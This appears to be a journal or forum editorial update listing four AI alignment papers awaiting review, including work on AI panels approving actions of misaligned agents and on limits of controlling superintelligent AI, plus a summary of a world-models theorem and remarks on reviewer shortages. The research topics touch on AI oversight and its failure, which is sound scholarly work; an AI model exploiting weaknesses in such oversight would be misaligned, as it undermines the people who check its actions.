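| *Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents* | When a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI's actions, even if no member is fully aligned | 0 of 2 |
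| *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* | When an AI trained on an imperfect stand-in for human values would cause a catastrophe | 0 of 2 |
| *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* | Whether capable agents must know how their environment works | 1 of 2 |
| *Superalignment Anti-Literature Review* | The limits of proposed methods for controlling superintelligent AI | 2 of 3 |

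The paper on world models addresses a question close to the one Conant and Ashby claimed to have answered in 1970. An earlier theorem showed that anyone who can query a sufficiently general and nearly optimal agent can approximately reconstruct its environment from the answers. It assumed that the agent never acts at random and fully observes its environment. The new paper removes both assumptions and also covers somewhat less general agents. A referee would have to judge the new notion of generality as well as the proof.

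The four papers needed nine reviewers in total and had three. Two of the three were for the survey, which may be because volunteers prefer papers that are easy to read, as Forum commenters seem to, or because the survey arrived before the other papers. If volunteers do prefer easier papers, the editors will have to find reviewers for the hardest proofs themselves.
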